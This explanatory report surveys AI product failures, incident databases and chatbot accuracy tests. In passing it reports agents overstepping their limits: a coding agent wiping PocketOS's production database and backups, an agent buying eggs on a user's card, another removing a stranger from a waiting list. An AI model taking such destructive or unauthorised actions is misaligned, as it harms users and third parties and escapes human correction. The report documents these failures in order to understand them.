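# Why AI systems in public use still make mistakes, from trivial to dangerous

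## What is an AI failure, and what makes one trivial or dangerous?

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) inside phones, office software, cars and police tools, and these products make mistakes in ordinary use. In the broadest sense, an AI failure is any wrong or harmful result from such a product. Examples include a phone notification that named the winner of a darts final before it was played and a robotaxi that drove into floodwater. These two failures have little in common except how the software was made.

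### A learned model inside a written product

If a payroll program overpays overtime, an engineer can find the line someone wrote to set the rate and fix it. There is no such line in a model, the trained neural network at the centre of an AI product. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input (such as a sentence or a photograph) into an output. Developers typically start with numbers that are close to random, run examples through the network, and measure how far each output falls from the one they wanted. A training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Further rounds, called post-training, refine the model for particular tasks.

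So nobody writes the resulting behaviour or can predict it from the model's numbers. Developers find out what a model does by running it on test cases, and they can only guess how it will behave on cases they have not tried. Success on hard tasks is not much help in predicting success on easy ones either. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review, describes general-purpose models that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects, which would be a strange combination in a person.

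The public uses a product that combines a model with instructions, search, tools, permissions and an interface. People design the other parts in the usual way, and their choices determine much of what happens after the model makes an error.

The darts notification is a good example. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, reached the UK in December 2024 with a function that combines missed alerts into one summary. On a Friday in early January 2025, some users of the BBC News app saw a summary that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler had won his semi-final the night before, but the final wasn't until that evening. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* reported that the other two items in the summary, on South Korea and flu, were accurate.

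The model caused only a small part of this failure, by turning a semi-final win into a championship. The rest came from product design. The programmer Willison (2024) believed that a small model, with three billion parameters, wrote these summaries on the phone itself, and he argued that nobody should let such a model summarize headlines without human review. Apple also made the summary look like the BBC's own alert, with only an icon to mark the difference. A better model would presumably have made fewer of these mistakes, but leaving the BBC's original headline on the screen would have made this one nearly harmless without changing the model.

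In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal a user has set. They coded 695 documented incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different set-ups, because the set-up largely determines what a person can see, stop and undo. Their cases come from public repositories, so they are evidence that this happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

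### Errors, malfunctions, misuse, incidents and hazards

An error is an output or action that is wrong by the standard of the task, such as a false sentence or a misread road sign. Many errors hurt nobody. A malfunction is a harmful or wrong result that neither the user nor the developer intended. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a system that works as built, as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to get money from her mother. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates malfunctions from malicious use, and puts systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, in a third category. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For example, making a voice model more accurate reduces its malfunctions but may also help the fraudster.

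"Incident" and "hazard" are words for events. The standard definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, where Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set them out after a review of more than thirty frameworks and laws. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

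- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of the same harms. Near misses therefore count as hazards.

These definitions are broad. Health includes mental health, and property includes an organisation's reputation, so even the darts notification could qualify as an incident because of the harm it did to the BBC's reputation. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so a list of incidents under this definition includes both scams and malfunctions. Perset and Aranda also define a more severe category, the serious incident, which covers deaths, serious harm to health and comparable damage. They accept that small incidents can add up to a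 serious one, and they leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

A false face match can be a hazard or an incident, depending on whether it causes harm. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations over six months, with one false positive and no arrests. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classes the trial as a hazard, though software generates its classifications and the OECD does not treat them as official views. In Florida, police reportedly arrested a commercial crabber after an allegedly false match, and the resulting harm makes that case an incident. The kind of error was the same, but people acted on it differently, and even a very low error rate is little help in predicting how they will act.

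### Five kinds of failure

It helps to sort failures by what goes wrong at the point where the product meets the world.

- False content. The consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, as Wang and colleagues recount.
- Wrong action. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.
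- Misperception of the physical world. A delivery robot in Chicago reportedly crashed into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass, one of the cases listed by Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*.
- Wrong judgement about a person. A false face match belongs here, and so does a moderation system that flags an innocent user's upload as prohibited material.
- Harmful conversation. Users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it kept making sexual advances after they had explicitly rejected them.

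The kinds of failure overlap, and some cases fit awkwardly. A machine that reads out names at a graduation produces false content if it says the wrong name, but fails to complete its task if it skips one. Atherton groups the graduation case with fabricated citations in court papers, as a failure of formal records, which is defensible but a little odd. Sorting failures is still useful because their causes differ, and it takes different engineers to fix a car that misjudges the depth of water and a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

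### Why the setting matters as much as the error

A few weeks before the darts notification, the same Apple feature condensed another BBC story into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was under arrest over the killing of a health insurance executive in New York, had not shot himself, as The New York Times' *Apple plans to disable AI features summarising news notifications* (2025) pointed out. The summarising error was much like the one in the darts case, but this one produced a false report of a shooting, about a living man in a homicide case.

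Five factors account for most of the difference between a trivial failure and a dangerous one: the stakes, whether anyone can undo the result, how many people it reaches, how soon somebody notices, and whether the people harmed chose to use the system. Perset and Aranda include the first three, as severity, reversibility and scale, in their list of dimensions of harm. The other two are not on that list, but actual incidents support adding them. An error that looks like a correct output spreads until somebody checks it, and nobody caught the errors in Deloitte's references until after publication. A person who dislikes a chatbot's answer can stop using it, but Wang and colleagues describe an agent that harmed someone who had never chosen to use it. While exploring a booking system, it removed a stranger from a waiting list and then could not put them back.

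Whether a failure can be reversed also depends on decisions people made before it happened. A deleted file can be recovered if the deletion went through a recycle bin and a copy survived, but nobody can add that protection after the file is gone.

By these measures, the darts notification was a minor failure. The stakes were low, the BBC spotted it the same day, and it was easy to correct. But the BBC had not chosen to have its headlines rewritten under its own name. Nobody outside Apple knows how many phones showed false summaries, because each phone summarizes its own mix of alerts and Apple has not disclosed how many reports it received.

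A somewhat more serious failure occurred on May 15, 2026, at the graduation ceremony of Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, Arizona. Graduates scanned cards as they crossed the stage, and an AI system was supposed to announce their names. The names on the loudspeaker and the big screen stopped matching the people receiving diplomas, and the system skipped some names entirely. The ceremony stopped nearly an hour in. Phoenix New Times' *Glendale Community College used AI at graduation and it went horribly* reports dozens of uncalled names and about a hundred affected graduates, while other local reports put the total in the hundreds. The audience booed loudly when the president, Tiffany Hernandez, blamed "a new AI system". She at first refused to let anyone walk again but relented minutes later, and a person read the names.

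Nobody was injured, and everybody present could see the failure. But a second walk could only partly make up for it at a one-time ceremony. Some families were already leaving, and at least one graduate has a stage photograph with somebody else's name and degree on the screen behind her. The students had not chosen the system. The cause is also unclear, because the college district declined to name the vendor and said it was reviewing what had happened. The fault may have been in the speech model, the card scanner or the code that synchronized them.

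The chat platform Discord had a worse failure that was harder to see. Its moderation system, which compares uploaded images with known harmful material, flagged pictures of grids, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and the inventory screen of the game Minecraft. Discord knew that such matching produces false positives and had planned for them. By its own account, in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), a flag was meant only to pause a user's uploads until a staff member had reviewed it. A bug instead banned users and stopped the bans from lifting automatically, so the harm came from a fault in how the product responded to false matches.

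About 8,200 Discord accounts lost access between May and early July 2026, and another 200 did so over one weekend before the company publicly acknowledged the problem in July. That is roughly one in 24,000 of the platform's 200 million or more monthly users, few enough for the problem to continue for about two months. Discord admitted it should have caught the problem sooner. Only Discord could reverse the bans, and users could do little except complain. The company says it has restored every account, but readers disputed this in a note attached to its announcement.

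The serious cases rate badly on several of the five factors. A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. A Waymo robotaxi reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. False face matches have allegedly put innocent people in custody, and lawsuits and press reports have linked several suicides to long conversations with chatbots. Adding the five factors into a score would not be sensible, because one death is worse than 8,400 lost accounts, however quickly somebody notices the death.

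### Three senses of "experimental"

People often explain such failures by calling AI experimental, and the word can mean quite different things.

Sometimes the maker of an AI system labels its output as possibly wrong. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reported that in January 2025 Apple switched off its news summaries and added a notice to summaries from other apps that the feature was still in development and might contain errors. That July the news summaries returned in a test version of the iPhone's software, now in italics. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes a red warning on the screen for turning them on: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Apple still listed the whole feature as "beta". Such a label truthfully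 discloses the risk, but it leaves the checking to readers, who presumably turned on summaries to read less.

The word can also describe behaviour that people can discover only by trying the system. Models have such behaviour because of how developers make them, whether or not the product carries a label. When Hernandez told the booing graduates, "That is a lesson learned for us," she was describing an experiment conducted in front of an audience. The AI Incident Database's *About* page argues for recording such lessons, as aviation and road safety bodies do, so that later developers can avoid repeating the mistakes. They can do that only if the details are made public. *AI reading of graduate names at Oakland University commencement draws pushback* (Shaykhet, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Michigan university planned to have AI read its graduates' names, over the objections of some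 students. Because Glendale's vendor is unnamed, people at Oakland have no easy way to check whether their university's system is the same one.

Finally, "experimental" can mean that nobody has agreed on what would make a system ready for release. Cars and medical devices come under older safety law, which at least partly defines when they are ready. For a headline summariser or a name reader, there is no generally accepted limit on errors and no set of tests that every maker has to pass first. Apple withdrew its summaries after complaints, restored them six months later because it judged that they had improved, and can also decide for itself when to drop the "beta" label.

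## What do public records of AI incidents show?

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI failures, so claims that failures are becoming more common mostly come from a few public collections, which researchers, volunteers and the OECD compile almost entirely from news reports. These collections are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often failures happen.

### Who enters a case, and how

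The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that work on it began in late 2018. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. They accept alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry doesn't mean that anyone has established the facts. Editors also group reports about the same event as one incident. By March 2026, the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

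People also compile the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository by hand. It is somewhat broader than the AIID because it includes controversies as well as incidents. Wang and colleagues counted 2,249 entries in the AIAAIC repository and 1,505 in the AIID.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news in many languages. In September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. The list was broad enough to include a warning by China's minister of state security about AI threats.

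MIT's incident tracker takes all its cases from the AIID. A language model reads the AIID's reports and labels each incident by who or what caused it, whether it was intentional, whether the system was already in use, and what harm followed. This is useful because none of the classification schemes hosted by the AIID has been applied to the whole database (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs the tracker, says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It still expects some labels to be wrong and treats the patterns as indicative.

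*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. The same event can appear in all three, so adding up their entries can count it more than once.

### The counts

The AIID's yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews counted 346 cases for 2025. The two figures probably differ because editors keep adding cases to past years. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026.

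The full-year figure for 2026 isn't available yet, but the database is growing faster. Its editors added 109 entries from February to April and 148 from May to July. Atherton, the AIID editor who writes its quarterly roundups, sorted the later batch by theme. The last column of this table is a rough division based on those themes.

| Theme, May to July 2026 | Entries | Mostly misuse? |
|---|---|---|
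| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Yes |
| Political and civic influence | 25 | Yes |
| Errors in legal, policy, press and other formal records | 19 | No |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | No |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | 12 | Yes |
| Privacy, identity and other synthetic media | 12 | Yes |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or personal risk | 11 | Mixed |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Mixed |
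| Policing, civil rights and public decisions | 8 | No |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | No |

### What remains without misuse

Much of the growth comes from people using AI to deceive other people. Of Cybernews's 346 cases, 179 involved deepfakes, meaning fake audio, video or images of people. Another 25 were frauds without deepfakes. The remaining 142 cases, or 41%, were neither.

The May to July batch has a similar share of malfunctions, at an estimated two-fifths of its 148 entries. Removing the four themes marked as mostly misuse leaves 72 entries, but some entries don't match their theme's label. Among the 72, four chatbot entries concern people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT about violent crimes, and at least five agent entries describe deliberate attacks. The political theme, which was removed, includes two malfunctions. In one, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, reportedly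 labelled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Reclassifying these eleven entries leaves 65. A few of those aren't malfunctions either, such as the fuel-pricing software that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices and presumably worked as its makers intended.

MIT's tracker classifies about half of all incidents since the database began as intentional. This is consistent with the other two estimates but is hardly independent confirmation, since all three draw on the same database.

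The tracker also lists only 2% of incidents as occurring before deployment. This figure doesn't show how many faults developers catch before release, because the tracker collects news about harm, and a model that fails in a laboratory rarely harms anyone outside it or attracts a reporter.

According to an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The number of these incidents could still have risen, so the falling share doesn't show that AI products are becoming more reliable. The 142 cases in 2025 that involved neither deepfakes nor fraud outnumber the total incidents that the AIID lists for any single year before 2022.

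The malfunctions vary, but the largest group in the recent batch is invented citations and quotations in court filings and official papers. Among the physical failures, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the major earthquake in Turkey in February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. From an earlier batch, Atherton lists a surveillance system that mistook a clarinet for a gun and sent a Florida school into lockdown, and a US National Weather Service map with made-up names for towns in Idaho.

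### What the records cannot show

The earthquake entry reached the database more than three years after the event. Such delays are common. One entry added in the winter of 2025–26 concerns a deepfake from the Delhi election of February 2020. A rise in new entries may therefore reflect work on a backlog of older incidents.

Editors' interests also influence the totals. In spring 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, looked more closely at the local press, and worked backwards through older cases. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They account for 14 of the 25 political entries. Without the Kosovo entries, the six themes not marked as mostly misuse would rise from 49% of the batch to 54%, so one editor's research changed the apparent balance between misuse and malfunction.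 Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The search was still worth doing, because the English-language press had largely ignored these cases. It has presumably ignored similar cases in many other countries where nobody has looked.

The overlap between two collections gives a clue to how many incidents they miss. Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AIID, and found only six in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from similar overlaps. AIAAIC had six of the AIID's 16 cases, or 37.5%. If it includes the same share of all such cases, its 20 imply a total of about 53. The two collections together hold 30, so both would have missed about 23.

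I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number.

The samples are tiny, and an incident may have "agent" in its title in one collection but not in the other, which would hide some of the overlap and inflate the estimated total. But both collections rely on the same press coverage, so famous cases tend to appear in both, and the true total could be higher. Failures that no journalist heard about are missing from both.

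Incidents are not counted consistently. One entry covers Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users, while two delivery robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart have separate entries. Collecting reports with software can also inflate the count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for US cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

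The most serious gap is that the records don't show how much people use AI. A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often a use goes wrong. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated the number of US chatbot users and applied failure rates from OpenAI's tests of successive models.

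By this estimate, conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations of this kind tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from about 60% to 33%. These trends are more believable than the exact numbers, because OpenAI's tests used deliberately challenging conversations and the calculation treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell.

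Without knowing how much each tool is used, we also can't compare companies by their incident counts. Cybernews found ChatGPT named in 35 cases in 2025, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, though most cases didn't name a tool. ChatGPT has far more users than the others, so its higher count isn't evidence that it is more dangerous.

### Duties to report

Aviation has better records than AI because airlines can't choose whether an accident becomes public. In the United States, aircraft operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates them. Road safety agencies likewise work from compulsory crash reports, including those from makers of self-driving cars. Both fields have reasonable figures for hours flown or miles driven, so researchers can calculate accident rates. Aviation also collects reports of near misses, and Sidhu and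 colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for this.

A few laws now oblige AI companies to report incidents, but they cover little of what the public collections contain:

- The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.
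- California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at a handful of developers of the most advanced models. These include catastrophic harm and deaths caused by loss of control over a model. Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition and applies from 2027.

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026. Under California's definition, companies would apparently not have to report the misread names at Glendale, the Discord bans or the deletion of PocketOS's database. The reports that companies do file may not improve public knowledge either, because California does not require public disclosure and nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them.

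Companies have a strong reason not to volunteer more about the harm their products cause. A detailed account of how a product hurt someone would help a plaintiff's lawyer, and courts can order a company to hand it over. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending. Many companies do log complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes as harm reports without using the word "harm". Aviation eased this problem by treating a first failure as something to learn from rather than punish, and McGregor wants the same approach for AI.

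Even a company that wanted to report every failure would miss those that its automated monitors don't detect and its users don't report. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define terms such as "failure", "hazard" and "misuse" and create a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor expects a hard political fight over its thresholds and advises governments to begin with security incidents, where companies already have practice sharing reports. Beginning there may well be easiest, but it would leave out most ordinary malfunctions, such as a false arrest or an invented court case.

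## How often do chatbots and AI search give wrong answers?

Incident records can't give an error rate, so testers put a fixed list of questions to a product and check every answer. Since late 2025, newspapers, broadcasters, charities and companies have published such tests of chatbots and of AI search, in which a search engine writes an answer above the usual links. Most of their headline error rates fall between 9% and 57%. Much of this spread comes from which questions the testers chose and what they counted as an error, though the products also differ.

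### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes at the top of a search page. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up that sells tools for building and checking models, to test them. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published with an answer key. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that 85% of the summaries were correct in October, when they relied on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

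One odd mistake came when Google was asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It answered that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him.

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the summaries, and on this measure Google got worse. According to the Times, the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), shows that these are shares of all answers, correct or not, to the 158 questions Oumi could assess in both rounds. As shares of the correct answers alone, they would be about 42% and 60%. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a rise, and the larger February sample of 1,609 answers gives a similar figure of 57%.

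The standard was strict because a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a summary, and the average summary made about three claims. Oumi compared the claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so the missing support may have been further down the same page. Those passages supported 67% of the individual claims. An unsupported claim may be true, but the link doesn't help the few readers who open it to confirm the claim.

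Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA's answer key contains mistakes and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected set, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That difference could still matter, because three points is a third of a 9% error rate.

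The objection about the choice of questions is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a screening round, which makes it harder than an ordinary quiz. But OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without internet access, and a search engine can presumably find many of the answers. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, and the company says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. So the error rate for everyday searches could be higher or lower than 9%.

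### Questions about the news

An AI model marked most of the answers in Oumi's test, whereas journalists marked the answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The study covers 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the questions in 14 languages, using the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity available in late May and early June 2025.

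The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini raised the overall rate a lot, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, nearly always including a sourcing fault. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

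The wording of the questions may have added to the sourcing faults, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would include. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since AI answers draw readers away from them. But they published their criteria and examples, and some of the errors are hard to excuse, such as Gemini's use of a satirical radio sketch as a source on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

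The BBC had run a smaller version in December 2024. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reported that 45 BBC journalists marked answers to 100 news questions and found significant problems in 51% of them. In the 2025 round, the BBC's own figure fell to 37%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the question set had changed, but the improvement is probably real, since the second round used free versions, which tend to be weaker than paid ones.

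About eight months later, researchers at Stanford University also used BBC stories and got a far better result. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes how they put 2,100 questions about same-day news to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (12%) were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 scored 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7%. The other chatbots were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the older GPT-4o-mini.

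Newer models probably explain some of the difference, but the question format also explains a lot. The Stanford questions were multiple choice, and each tested one detail, such as a number or a place. When the chatbots had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. The researchers also added a small false detail to some questions about US and Canadian news, as a user might by misremembering a name. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these.

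Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 79% for questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 89% and 91% for the other five regional services. The chatbots read Hindi well enough, but their search tools often failed to find the Hindi article and returned an English page with different figures. Over 70% of all errors in the study came from finding nothing useful or relying on the wrong source.

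A third test of news answers came from Forum AI, a company that trains AI judges to match the opinions of human experts. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error. The share was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

### Questions about voting and money

A wrong answer about a voting deadline can keep someone from voting, and a wrong answer about a tax rule can cost them a lot of money. Chatbots have difficulty with such rules because the rules vary by place and change often, while pages with the old rules stay online.

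The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research group, tested six models in June 2026 on voting rules in ten US states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) covers 2,400 answers. Of these, 1,800 were answers to ordinary voter questions, half in English and half in Spanish, and the other 600 were responses to false claims about elections.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 did best at 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall share fell to 55%, mostly because the models left out details they had included in English.

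In Arizona, for example, five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for voters to fix a signature that officials can't match. They said voters had five business days after the election, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. With an election on Tuesday, November 3, a voter who trusted the chatbot could have been two days late.

ISD picked states with recent changes in the law or a history of disputes, so its figures are probably worse than a national average. It also accessed five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that companies add to their public apps.

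A later test covered seven public products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran it for a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for the US broadcaster NPR the day before the midterm elections, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

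*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an NPR story, describes a test in which Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude and Copilot accounted for three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit that ran the test says it got comparable results on Claude's website.

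Among the recent tests, the highest overall failure rate was for questions about money. Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, put 121 questions to 18 models, asking each question five times. Randall (2026) reported in September, in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, that the 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, failed 39% of the time, while the free Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82%.

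To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list. More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance 2.3%, together about 5% of all answers. The true share of answers containing something false must be higher, since the remaining third of failures probably includes wrong calculations, but it could be far below the 57% failure rate. Saturn's business also depends on people continuing to use advisers, which is a reason to examine such a demanding standard closely.

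### Why the figures differ so much

Errors in several of these tests can be counted narrowly or broadly. The table compares the two counts. It also includes a figure for election answers in Forum AI's study, taken from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews (Webb) | 9% gave a wrong answer | 61% were wrong or not fully supported by the links |
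| News (EBU) | 20% had a significant accuracy problem | 45% had a significant problem of any kind |
| Voting, June, in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 12% were outdated or inaccurate | 29% were outdated, inaccurate or incomplete |
| Voting, October (McQue) | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate |
| Elections (Bloomberg Government) | 36% had a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |
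| Money (Randall) | About 5% had an invented or outdated rule | 57% missed at least one required point |

The narrow counts are all between 5% and 20%, except for Forum AI's. The broad ones run from 14% to 90%. The narrow counts are the better guide to how often a chatbot will tell someone something false, but the broad ones also matter. ISD treats only the 12% as potentially misleading, yet its definition of an incomplete answer includes those that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. An answer that gives the right voting rules but omits the deadline may do as much damage as one that gives the wrong deadline.

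Some testers instead grade how serious the problems in answers are. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported that a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic", which is worrying but doesn't mean that a fifth were false.

The choice of questions has just as large an effect. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Saturn's models failed 46% of its easiest questions and 88% of its hardest. Chatbots can also give a fact when asked about it directly but omit it when asked a broader question. When ISD asked directly about a four-digit identification field on Utah's postal ballots, 10 of 12 answers explained that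 officials could check the signature instead. Only four of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting in Utah did.

Error rates vary especially widely between tests when the questions are built on falsehoods. NewsGuard's *New report ranks chatbots by performance as average fail rate doubles* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. In ISD's test, the models endorsed false claims in about 1% of English answers. Newer models may explain some of that gap, but ISD also used well-known election controversies, which journalists had already debunked at length. Its researchers warn that newer or more local rumours could be harder for the models.

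The results also depend on the model versions tested, which go out of date quickly. Companies have since released successors to all the versions that ISD and Stanford tested, and the EBU's figures describe free products from the middle of 2025. The 45% is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how many they make now, though people still quote it as though it described chatbots in general.

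Chatbots' rankings on one subject may not carry over to another. ChatGPT did best in ISD's test and in Forum AI's, and far better than Claude in the October voting test. Agreement among three separate testers is more convincing than any one result. But Claude led Saturn's test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did worst on Stanford's altered questions.

Most of these tests don't compare AI answers with the alternatives. The Decoder criticized Oumi's study for this, arguing that ordinary web pages contain errors too and that people might have ended up with worse answers without the summaries. The Saturn study does not appear to have tested human advisers on the same 121 questions under the same all-or-nothing rule, and many advisers might have failed.

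*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports one of the few comparisons between chatbots and search engines. NPR and NewsGuard tested both with queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The test covered only one subject, but on that subject, replacing a search engine with a chatbot would have reduced the number of false claims people saw.

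### Different answers on different days

A chatbot can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong an hour later. Models choose their words partly at random, search results shift, and companies change their products with little notice. Google can produce an accurate summary and an inaccurate one for the same search seconds apart. Digital Today's *Google AI Overviews wrong 1 in 10 answers* noted that Google may also use different models for different searches within AI Overviews.

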